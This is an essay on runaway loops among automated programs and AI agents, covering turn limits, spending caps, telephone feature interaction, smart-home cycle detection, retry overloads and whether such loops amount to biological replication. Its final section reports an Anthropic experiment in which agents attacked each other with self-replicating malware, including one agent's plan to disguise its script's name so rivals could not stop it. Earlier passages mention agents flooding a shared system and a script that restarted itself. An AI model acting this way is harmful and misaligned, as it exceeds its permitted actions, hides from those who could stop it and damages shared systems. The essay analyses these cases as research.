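Frameworks for building agents usually let developers limit the number of rounds. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, stops a run with an error if the run exceeds a maximum number of turns. LangChain warns that switching off its limit can lead to infinite loops.

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. Developers may leave out a loop's limit, set it to a value that has no effect, or put it somewhere the loop doesn't pass through. In a project called bisheng, the main loop called the model repeatedly and could end only if the model stopped requesting tools. The code contained a command to leave a loop, but it applied only to a smaller loop inside the main one.

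A limit on each run can also fail when two agents write to each other, because every message may start a new run. If each agent can take up to 20 turns to deal with a message but usually needs only two, neither reaches its limit, however long the exchange lasts. To catch such a loop, the system would have to carry the count over from one message to the next, as with hop limits, or count the messages between each pair of agents. okodi suggests raising an alarm after about ten exchanges on the same task.

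### What spending caps miss

A spending cap works whatever path a loop takes, but only if it stops the agent instead of just sending a warning. Milkie Way's $7 budget, for example, did not stop its loop. Churchill makes the same point about the financial company's agent, which had no spending cap. At $3.30 a call, a $200 cap would have stopped it after about 60 calls, or roughly 15 seconds.

A cap low enough to catch a loop early can also interrupt expensive but legitimate work. ZenML lists a warning at 80% of the daily budget among GetOnStack's proposed safeguards, which would give people a chance to decide before the cap takes effect. But in a loop as fast as the financial company's, a warning at $160 would have come only three seconds before a $200 cap.

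Loops that use few tokens can stay below any reasonable cap. An exchange that uses 300 tokens an hour could go on for months without anyone noticing it on a bill. Ash's two shell scripts could run without calling a language model, so a limit on turns or tokens would not have affected them. An automatic expiry time for every script or job that an agent starts would have ended both.

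## Whether loops can be found before they run

Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for 30 months while each did what its developer intended. Testing either bot alone would not have revealed the loop, because it took both to produce it. Programs that each meet their own specifications can still loop when they run together, so testing them one at a time cannot rule out loops.

Tests of a single program are still useful. They can confirm that an autoresponder ignores mail marked as automatic, which protects it from loops with any program that marks its mail. Where no program has such a safeguard, someone has to examine how the programs behave together.

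Fifty programs make 1,225 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss loops that need three or more programs. If Alice's phone forwards calls to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's and Carol's to Alice's, the three form a loop although no two of them do. Any three programs can form such a loop in two directions, so 50 programs allow 39,200 possible loops of three and about 1.4 million of four. A 51st program adds 50 pairs and 2,450 possible loops of three.

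A computer can check whether a group of programs could form a loop without trying each possible cycle. If an arrow is drawn from each program to every other program it can trigger, the computer only has to follow each arrow once, and fifty programs have at most 2,450 arrows between them. The difficulty is finding out which programs can trigger which.

### Call forwarding and other telephone features

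Telephone engineers faced this problem long before Wikipedia bots existed. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let telephone companies add features such as call forwarding to a basic phone line. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, uses the term "feature interaction" for any way in which one feature changes the effect of another. Different people may build the features at different times, and each feature has to work alone and in combination with others.

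In the simplest loop, Bob forwards his calls to Carol and Carol forwards hers to Bob. When Alice calls Bob, the call passes back and forth between the two lines. Asterisk, a program for running telephone exchanges, prevents this by recording whom it has dialled for each call and ending the call if it is about to dial the same person again. An exchange can also limit how many times it forwards a call. Neither method requires anyone to find the loop in advance.

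Asterisk's check suits phones that always forward to the same number. According to a later bug report, people can now also forward an incoming call by hand to any number. If Carol forwards one call back to Bob this way, the exchange dials Bob twice even though there is no automatic loop.

Zave also describes a loop in which the two programs never send each other anything. A feature called "Call ASAP" waits until two phones are free, then calls its owner and connects the other person. If a step fails, it tries again shortly after. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on the phone. When she hangs up, both copies start at about the same time and block each other. They fail, wait the same length of time and fail again, although both phones are free between attempts. Random waiting times, as in retries with jitter, would let one copy get through.

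Researchers on feature interaction divided the work into detecting possible interactions, separating good ones from bad ones, and preventing only the bad ones. Zave stresses the second step, because much of the literature treated every interaction as a fault. The same forwarding settings, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol, can produce a good interaction or a bad one. A call for Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk. It should not if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday and Carol, his secretary, is taking his calls.

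The researchers also found ways to prevent some conflicts by design. For example, several features may be able to handle a call to a busy line, by taking a message, forwarding the call or trying again later. If the exchange applies only the one with the highest priority, developers can add a new feature without rewriting the old ones. But this requires one system that controls all the features. Zave expected internet telephony to ease only one of the eight common causes of conflict she lists, signals with more than one meaning, and thought decentralisation would create new opportunities for conflict.

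### Searching home automation rules for cycles

Home automation rules are easier to search than most software because each has a stated trigger and action. A typical search has four steps:

1. Treat each rule as a point.
2. Draw an arrow from one rule to another if the action of the first can set off the trigger of the second.
3. Look for a path of arrows that returns to its starting point.
4. Check whether the conditions attached to those rules can hold together. A rule that applies only when someone is home and one that applies only when the house is empty would normally not form a loop.

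One rule can trigger another through the physical environment instead of through software. For example, a rule that turns on a heater can trigger a rule that opens the window when the temperature rises, although neither rule mentions the other's device.

*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* compared 90 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform pair by pair and found a loop in one, LightUpTheNight, that made lights flash. Checking two rules for every kind of interference took at most 1.2 seconds on a phone. At that speed, comparing a new rule with 49 existing ones takes less than a minute, and checking all 1,225 pairs among the 50 rules takes under 25 minutes.

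Finding longer loops requires searching the whole graph. Wang, Datta and colleagues did this for rules from IFTTT in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019). They collected 315,393 published rules, but IFTTT does not disclose which rules each customer has switched on. They therefore assembled plausible sets of 2 to 60 rules, for example by favouring popular rules or drawing all the rules from a few services. For each selection method, they tested 50 sets of each size.

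Sets with more than 15 rules contained at least one loop on average. Most loops involved two or three rules, and the longest, in a set of 30, involved nine. In one loop, a rule phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar, and another added an appointment whenever they missed a call. Each missed call would add an appointment and trigger another call, until the user answered.

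These are possible loops in invented households. Wang and colleagues could not see the extra conditions that people attach to their rules, so they assumed that any action that might set off a trigger would. This assumption makes loops look more common than they are.

The method can also miss loops. To decide which actions affect which triggers, the researchers trained a program on IFTTT's written descriptions. The version that missed the fewest links missed 9.2% of them and wrongly reported links in 22.3% of the pairs that had none. A search finds a loop only if the program has identified every link in it. If the misses were independent, the search would overlook about a quarter of three-rule loops and more than half of nine-rule loops.

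Alhanahnah, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *IOTCOM*, checked by hand how often their tool raised false alarms. They randomly divided 3,732 SmartThings and IFTTT apps into 622 groups of six, and the tool reported 2,883 problems, with loops among the three most common kinds. They then read the code or definition of every app in 30 of the groups. The tool had found about 95% of the real problems in those groups, but only 48% of its warnings were correct. They did not give separate figures for loops.

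One false alarm concerned a rule that sent a phone notification when rain was forecast. The tool reported that notifications could trigger the rule again, but the rule responded only to notifications from a particular weather service. In another reported loop, one app switched lights off when a light sensor detected that the room was bright, a second app switched a light back on after it went off, and the sensor then triggered the first app again.

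A user who finds that one of two warnings is wrong may start to ignore both. Tools built for one platform may also do poorly on another. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) tested six publicly available tools on 129 faulty pieces of configuration from Home Assistant, a popular smart home platform, and found all six ineffective at detecting or repairing the faults. The faults were of many kinds, so the result is only weak evidence about loops.

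### Predicting an overload from a model

A map of triggers is less useful for metastable failures, because nearly every service has clients that retry, so the cycle is almost always present. Predicting a failure requires knowing whether a surge can start that cycle. At the HotOS workshop in May 2025, Isaacs and colleagues, most of them at AWS or universities, presented a way to predict this.

Their example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times, and the queue holds 150 requests. The formula from Huang and colleagues puts the highest load that is safe under all circumstances at about 1.7 requests a second, because five retries can multiply the load by six. The server normally receives more than that, so it is vulnerable, but the formula does not show how large a disturbance would bring it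 down.

Isaacs and colleagues use four methods, each slower and more realistic than the one before:

| Method | What it represents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Probabilities of moving between states | Seconds |
| Simulation | Individual requests, timeouts and retries | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real network and servers, but no real work | Hours |
| Stress test | The service itself | Hours or more |

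The Markov chain describes the server by two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For each combination, it gives the most likely next change, which can be drawn as an arrow. From most points with a short queue, the arrows lead back to an empty one. Beyond about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to be retried, they lead towards a full queue, where the server stays.

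The model predicted that a server with room to queue 150 requests would probably not recover from a surge, but that one with room for only 35 would. The researchers simulated both, raising the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returning it to 5 for half an hour. The server with the long queue stayed overloaded, and the one with the short queue recovered. Each server processes 10 requests a second, so a queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear. A queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds, which is short enough for answers to arrive before the clients time out. An engineer could therefore prevent this failure by shortening the queue, without changing the retries.

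The Markov chain is fast enough for engineers to try thousands of settings and then simulate only a few dozen of them. But it replaces individual timers and retry counts with averages, and the resulting errors grow as retries multiply the load, which is when accuracy matters most. Results from the more realistic methods, simulation and emulation, also differ. After the surge, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why.

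So far, the researchers have simulated at most three services that depend on each other. They acknowledge that predictions have little practical value until a stress test of the real service confirms them. AWS teams were already using the method to find risky settings. Five months later, the programs that manage leases in EC2 were overwhelmed by their own retries. It is unclear whether anyone had modelled those programs.

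### Where the searches stop

All these methods require knowing in advance what can trigger what, but some links exist only while the programs run. Zave describes a service that forwards Alice's office calls to wherever she is. When her schedule places her in the office, the service forwards the calls to her office phone, which sends them back to the service. The forwarding rules are the same all day, but the loop exists only while her schedule places her there. Smart-home apps present a similar problem because the user chooses, when installing an app, which lamp it controls. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* had to add code to the apps to report these choices.

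Loops are even harder to find in advance when agents can message whomever they choose. If any of 50 agents can message any other, the map has 2,450 arrows and 39,200 possible cycles of three agents. A search would report all of these cycles without showing which ones to prevent.

Loops are also harder to find in advance when the systems involved have different owners. AWS can model its own services, and Wikipedia's bots leave a public record, but nobody has a list of the world's autoresponders and their settings. Pan and colleagues managed without such a list for network servers by sending them test messages and mapping the replies. This worked because a server usually gives the same reply to a given message every time, whoever sends it. A company's support system may not, and few companies would accept thousands of test tickets.

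In the remaining cases, the instructions are in ordinary language. Agents can load "skills", which are written instructions for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and one agent may use skills from several authors at once. *SkillFusion* (2026) addresses conflicts that arise when the instructions of individually useful skills interact. Its system uses a language model to label possible interactions and re-examines the doubtful ones. This extends the search to text that no solver can process directly, but the result is a judgement that may be wrong rather than a proof.

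Part of an agent's behaviour is still visible in ordinary code. Hou and colleagues built a tool that translates programs from eight agent frameworks into a common form, maps the paths by which a model's output can lead to another call, and checks whether a limit covers each path. They ran it on 6,549 projects. Its 74 warnings included the 68 confirmed loops, so about 92% were correct, compared with 48% for the smart-home tool. It deliberately leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, which would usually include two agents that keep politely answering each other.

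### A warning or a series of ordinary bugs

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) see cases like the flash crash as a warning about systems of many agents. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than 40 contributors from universities and AI companies. They argue that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation" although the systems will soon interact, and that making each system safe individually will not make the group safe. This extends the argument from combinations to agents that also adapt to each other.

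They add two reasons to expect worse. Competition favours agents that act faster than people can supervise, which leaves less time to stop a loop. And if a few models make decisions for many agents, those agents may all react the same way at the same time. Anthropic later saw something like this when its job-managing agents flooded a shared system with 2.4 million requests.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they had little direct evidence. They knew of no chaotic behaviour in the most advanced AI systems, and most research on unstable groups of agents used small, abstract games. Their main real-world example of a feedback loop is the flash crash, and it remains unclear whether the trading programs sustained the fall or only deepened it.

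The opposing view is that these incidents are ordinary bugs that people soon fix. The best evidence for it comes from Wikipedia, where at most about 4% of the reverts that Geiger and Halfaker studied belonged to real fights. Editors had already resolved every fight the two researchers found, often by changing a single bot.

But not every loop is well described as a bug. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a metastable failure can occur in code with no explicit bug. And although a single loop may soon be fixed, the same type can recur years later. Young's exchange with a ticket system in 2002 and BitGo's in 2026 had almost the same mechanism, even though the standard that would have prevented both had existed since 2004.

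*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes recent security incidents involving agents partly to growing capabilities and partly to language model researchers overlooking the older literature on software agents. This explanation fits both views. If it is right, some remedies already exist, but new developers have to rediscover them.

Both sides rely mostly on published incidents, which are not a representative sample. People write about loops that cost $72,000 or fill a mailing list, but rarely about one that a limit stopped after 16 rounds. Suppose 1,000 loops occur and 10 do serious harm. If people report half of the harmful loops and one in 200 of the others, the public record will contain about ten cases, half of them serious. A reader would conclude that half of all loops do serious harm, when the true share is 1%, and that loops are a hundred times rarer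 than they are.

This weakens the warning, because the typical loop is probably much milder than the typical reported one. The warning still matters, though, because one severe failure can matter more than hundreds of harmless ones, and companies may keep their worst incidents private. The bias also affects the opposing view. Engineers usually publish an account of a loop after finding and fixing its cause, so nearly every published loop has been fixed, and loops that nobody has noticed cannot appear in the record.

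Counts that start from all programs or all events avoid most of this bias. Hou and colleagues checked 6,549 projects, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found unlimited loops in 47 (0.7%). In their scans, Pan and colleagues found many servers that could take part in a loop, and the public comments on Moltbook contained very few long exchanges. These counts don't measure harm, but they suggest that the conditions for a loop are much more common than long-running loops, at least where researchers have been able to look.

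Companies that stop loops automatically could fill part of the gap. AWS, for example, could publish how many functions it monitors for loops and how many it stops each month. These counts would include the short, harmless loops that nobody writes about, and over several years they would show whether loops become more common as customers connect more programs.

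## How close these loops come to replication

A fork bomb multiplies like bacteria, but bacteria also evolve. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* presents the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection is "substrate neutral", meaning it can act on anything that fits its logic, even without cells or DNA. The conditions for evolution can therefore also serve as a test for programs and messages.

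### What biologists require

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea of replicators in 1976 and later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three basic properties: they last, they produce many copies, and the copies are accurate. His definition includes a photocopied page. The philosopher David Hull defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications" (quoted in Zachar and Szathmáry's *A New Replicator*, 2010). A photocopied page would meet Hull's definition only if someone also copied the copies.

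Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, started from populations instead of copies. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to share their parents' success. He did not specify how inheritance works, and it need not be exact. If large parents tend to have large offspring, a population can evolve towards larger size even if no offspring is a copy of its parent.

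The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a test to distinguish replication from autocatalysis, a process whose product helps make more of itself. Suppose a cycle turns one A into two As, and someone replaces the A with a variant, B. The cycle is replication if it now makes two Bs, but only autocatalysis if it goes back to making As or stops.

Researchers also asked how many variants a system can preserve. Szathmáry (2000), in *The evolution of replicators*, calls heredity limited if the possible types are fewer than the individuals in a realistic population, or about as many, and unlimited if the types far outnumber the individuals. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. A reviewer of *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system* argued that Darwinian evolution requires unlimited heredity, while Zachar and Szathmáry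 allow for limited evolution with limited heredity.

Biologists do not agree on where replicators begin. Zachar and Szathmáry apply the word to anything autocatalytic that some selection process can sort, even if it has no variants. They reserve "unit of evolution" for things with heritable differences that affect their success. Whether a fork bomb is a replicator is therefore partly a choice of words, but whether it can evolve is not. Four questions cover the main conditions:

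1. **Growth:** Does the number of copies grow?
2. **Cause:** Does the thing help to cause its own copying?
3. **Inheritance:** If it differs from others of its kind, do its copies share the difference?
4. **Effect:** Does the difference change how many further copies it leaves?

### What selection needs

Suppose a computer runs 1,000 copies each of two variants of a program. In each round, a copy of one variant leaves 2.0 copies on average, and a copy of the other leaves 1.9. The ratio of the faster variant to the slower one grows by a factor of 2.0/1.9, or about 1.05, per round. After 20 rounds, the faster variant outnumbers the slower one by 2.8 to 1. If both variants left 2.0 copies, each would have about a billion copies by then, but the ratio would still be 1 to 1.

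Growth is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for selection. Factors of 1.0 and 0.95 also give a ratio of 2.8 to 1 after 20 rounds, even though one variant stays constant in number and the other shrinks. The variants also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with plenty of food if they divide at different rates.

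Lewontin also describes a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, then added RNA to start the process. Copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If the two started in equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so their ratio would not have changed.

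Selection also takes more time than most fork bombs have. If one copy of each program variant started in a process table with 32,768 places, the table would fill in the 15th round, with the faster variant ahead by only about 2 to 1. A lead of 100 to 1 takes 90 rounds, and a program that doubled for that long would have more than 10²⁷ copies. Lasting selection on a computer therefore requires old copies to end and make room for new ones.

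### The questions applied to each kind of loop

| Loop | Growth | Cause | Inheritance | Effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two autoresponders | No | Yes | Quoted text only | No | Each program sends its own stored notice |
| Autoresponders on a mailing list | Yes | A few copies do | Quoted text only | No | Most copies trigger nothing |
| Servers exchanging errors | Rarely | Yes | No | No | Each server's rules determine its reply |
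| Duplicate TFTP blocks | Rarely | Yes | No | No | The sender reads every block from one file |
| ARPANET updates | Until buffers filled | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a circle | No number could replace both others |
| Fork bomb | Yes | Yes | Only with some methods | No known case | The copies are identical |
| Cloud function that triggers itself | If m is above 1 | Yes | In saved files | No known case | The function treats all files alike |
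| Retries | Up to a limit | Indirectly | No | Does not build up | The client repeats its original request |
| Reverting bots and lamp rules | No | Indirectly | No | No | One page or lamp switches between states |
| ARMM's posts | No | Yes | Yes | No | A single chain had no rivals |
| Booksellers' prices | No | Yes | Yes | No | Each seller had only one price |
| Agents' messages | Rarely | Yes | Loosely | Unknown | Agents reword what they read |

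### Notices, retries and reverts

A vacation notice leads to more notices, but the mail program writes each one from its stored text. If a fault garbled one notice on the way, the next would be correct again. Zachar and Szathmáry discuss a similar case, birds' nests. Nests multiply as birds do, and a bird that needs a nest to breed cannot multiply without one. But in their example the bird builds each nest from scratch, so the information lies in the bird. Likewise, the information for each notice lies in the mail program.

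If two autoresponders each quote the message they answer, a spelling mistake in the first message can reappear in every later one. The mistake doesn't affect the loop, because autoresponders answer correct and misspelled messages alike. It could affect the loop if a spam filter blocked messages containing a certain word, since only chains without that word would continue.

A mailing list sends out many copies of a message, but most of them produce no more copies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains Dawkins's distinction between germ-line replicators, which can become ancestors of further copies, and dead-end replicators, which cannot. On a list of 1,000 members with five autoresponders, 995 of every 1,000 copies are dead ends.

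When a client retries, it resends the original request, so a change to one attempt would not appear in the next. Some requests lead to more repeats than others, which looks like selection. Suppose half of all new requests are slow, and 90% of slow attempts fail, compared with 50% of quick ones. With up to three retries, a slow request leads to 3.44 attempts on average and a quick one to 1.88, so slow requests make up 65% of attempts.

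That share would not keep rising if the failure rates stayed the same. New requests come from users and programs, not from earlier attempts, and half of them are slow each time. The overload is what spreads during a retry storm, because each repeat makes other requests more likely to fail, whatever they contain.

Reverting bots do not even produce a growing number of copies, because a Wikipedia page has only one current text. Each bot writes the form its own rules require. If an editor had introduced a third way of writing one of Mathbot's links, Mathbot's next update would presumably have replaced it instead of passing it on.

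### Exact copies and growing text

Fork bombs multiply fast, but their copies are normally identical. Many accidental ones start every copy from the same file, as the LiteLLM malware did, so a change in one running process is not passed on to the copies it starts. When a Unix program uses the "fork" operation, however, the new process receives a copy of its parent's memory. If a fault shortened one process's pause between copies, its descendants would inherit the shorter pause and make more copies of their own.

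Such a fork bomb could meet all the conditions for selection, but a useful fault is very unlikely to occur in the fraction of a second before the process table fills. Zachar and Szathmáry call things that multiply without variation exact replicators. If two different fork bombs ran on one computer, selection could still favour the faster one, but only until it had displaced the other and no variation remained.

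The Usenet bot ARMM came closer to replication in one respect: each of its posts copied headers from the previous post and added text, so a difference in an early post could survive in all later ones. But the loop was probably a single chain, and the bot reacted to its own posts regardless of what text had accumulated in their headers. If two chains with different text had run at once, neither would have had an advantage until the headers grew too long for some server to accept.

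Differences in the booksellers' prices also persisted. If the first price had been 10% higher, every later price would have been 10% higher, because each program multiplied the other seller's price by a fixed factor. But each seller had only one price for the book at a time, and a higher price did not make either program update more often.

### Why the ARPANET updates came closest

The ARPANET's routing updates met all the conditions for selection, though with only a few variants. Faults had apparently changed an update's number from 44 to 40 and then to 8, and the network's nodes, called IMPs, stored and forwarded each new number. The updates therefore pass Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test, because a copy numbered 40 led to more copies numbered 40 and did not revert to 44.

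An update's number also affected whether an IMP copied it. An IMP that held update 8 would accept 40 and pass it on, but it would discard 44. Each IMP kept only one number for updates from IMP 50, so the three updates competed for the same place, much as alternative versions of a gene compete for one position on a chromosome in Dawkins's account.

However, no variant could keep an advantage, because the three replaced each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The more IMPs held 8, the more places 40 could take, but as 40 spread, it made room for 44. Rosen found the three numbers in strict rotation, so they were about equally common. Lewontin's third principle requires offspring to share their parents' success, but here a variant that succeeded in one round was replaced in the next.

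This circle also kept the copying going. If one number had counted as later than both others, the update carrying it would soon have reached every IMP, and the copying would have stopped. Bacteria, by contrast, continue to multiply after they win a competition. Under the engineers' corrected rule, 8 still replaces 44 and 44 still replaces 40, but neither replaces 8, which breaks the circle.

There were only 64 possible sequence numbers, and dropped bits could turn 44 into just seven others (40, 36, 32, 12, 8, 4 and 0), because its binary form contains three 1s. Rosen mentions that dropped bits sometimes come back, but this would only restore one of the same eight numbers. Updates filled the buffers of IMPs across the network, so the copies probably outnumbered the 64 possible types. By Szathmáry's definition, that makes their heredity limited.

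The rest of each update, which listed neighbours and delays, could have varied in far more ways, and IMPs would have passed on those changes too. But they compared only the sequence numbers, so a changed delay would not have made an update more or less successful. In this case, the three updates were identical apart from their sequence numbers.

### Copying by other machinery

None of these messages or processes copies itself unaided. IMPs copied the updates, operating systems start the processes, and mail servers deliver the notices. Comparing a message with a living thing may therefore seem wrong.

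But viruses and genes also depend on other machinery. A virus needs an infected cell to copy it. No biologist has ever believed that DNA on a glass slide could start copying itself, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics took Dawkins to mean this. In Spiegelman's experiments, the RNA evolved even though the researchers supplied the enzyme that copied it.

It matters more whether the machinery copies changes to the original. Szathmáry explains that a cell copies DNA by a general method that works for almost any sequence. IMPs likewise forwarded whatever number they had accepted, and a mail program can quote any text. A vacation program, by contrast, sends its stored notice whatever the incoming message says. Anyone with two test accounts could check this by changing one message in a loop and seeing whether the change lasts for several rounds.

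Selection requires more than machinery that copies changes faithfully. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Dawkins's distinction between active replicators, which influence their own chance of being copied, and passive ones, which do not. The ARPANET's sequence numbers were active in this sense. The text in quoted emails and in ARMM's headers was passive, because the programs that copied it did not react to its content.

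### Loops that resemble flames

A flame maintains itself by heating fresh fuel until it burns. Szathmáry, repeating an example from Maynard Smith, notes that fire makes more fire, but its colour, shape and temperature depend on the conditions around it. A fire started by a match is no different from one started by a burner.

In a metastable failure, once retries keep a server overloaded, it makes little difference whether a power cut or a celebrity's photo started the overload. Engineers can end it by cutting off requests, even if they don't yet know what triggered it. Similarly, two vacation autoresponders exchange the same notices regardless of who wrote the first message, unless the notices quote it.

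Some chemical cycles are an even closer parallel to the vacation programs. Zachar and Szathmáry describe cycles in which each turn uses up one molecule and makes another like it. The number of molecules stays constant as long as raw material arrives, but side reactions can use them up and end the cycle. An email loop with m = 1 works the same way, except that lost messages, rather than side reactions, can end it.

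The ARPANET updates are less like flames than a server overload is, because their sequence numbers preserved a trace of the fault that started the loop. An overload leaves no such trace, so engineers have to look for the cause in logs.

Stephen Pyne of Arizona State University suggests that fire may be more like a virus than a Bunsen burner, since it depends on living things for its fuel and oxygen. Retries similarly depend on their clients. But a virus can pass on a mutation to its descendants in a new host, while a flame that moves to a different fuel takes its colour from that fuel.

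### What language-model agents add

Agents can pass on text with changes, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word sequences. Some texts prompt more replies than others. If agents tended to answer messages that end in a question, and to end their own replies with one as a result, such endings could spread. In the hour-long relay between Ash and Flux, however, the questions came from a researcher's instruction, so they are not evidence of this process.

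Rewording can erase a difference between messages before selection has spread it. The biologist George Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required the effect of selection on a gene to be several times larger than the gene's own rate of change. Suppose messages with a certain phrase lead to 2.0 new messages each, and messages without it lead to 1.9. If one in ten replies drops the phrase, each message with it leads to only 1.8 new messages that contain it, so the phrase's share of messages shrinks despite its advantage. Its share grows only if fewer than one reply in twenty drops it.

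The chains also have to last long enough for a small advantage to matter. Very few did on Moltbook, where the average comment received 0.07 replies.

Similar texts are weak evidence of inheritance among agents, because copies of one model often write the same thing independently. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. A researcher who only counted titles might conclude that the title had spread from agent to agent. To show inheritance, the researcher would have to trace which agent had read which text, or change a text and see whether the change reappeared in other agents' writing.

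Agents can avoid the problem of rewording by copying files exactly, and they can write and start programs. People have long designed worms that copy themselves between computers, and in some experiments self-copying programs have arisen from random code. An agent could produce such a program without being asked and edit each copy before starting it. These changes would be deliberate, but Lewontin's principles apply regardless of how the differences arise.

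The accidental cases described so far fell short of that. The AI Scientist's script restarted itself, and offbyone42's hook started new sessions from the same settings. Neither account describes one copy passing changes to the next.

### Anthropic's self-replicating code

In Anthropic's experiment, three agents with incompatible tasks attacked each other with what the company calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Some of their scripts ran in a loop, but a looping script does not necessarily copy itself, and the company does not explain in any of its examples how any copying worked.

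Anthropic reported how the conflicts ended and how long they lasted, but not how many copies of a program existed, how many generations there were, or whether later copies inherited changes from earlier ones. Its results therefore don't show whether the models' code met the conditions for selection.

One published excerpt does show a difference that could affect survival. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its script a harmless-looking name with a new random part for each installation, which would make it hard for other agents to stop the script by searching for its name. But a name that works well would not pass to the next copy, because each installation gets a new one. The agent's plan for choosing names persists instead, so the agent again corresponds to the bird and the script to the nest.

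The malware grew more aggressive, perhaps because the agents rewrote their programs after each setback, or perhaps because harsher versions survived more often and left more copies. Anthropic's excerpts, in which agents discuss their next moves, fit deliberate rewriting better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to record which copy each program came from, what had changed, and how many further copies it left.
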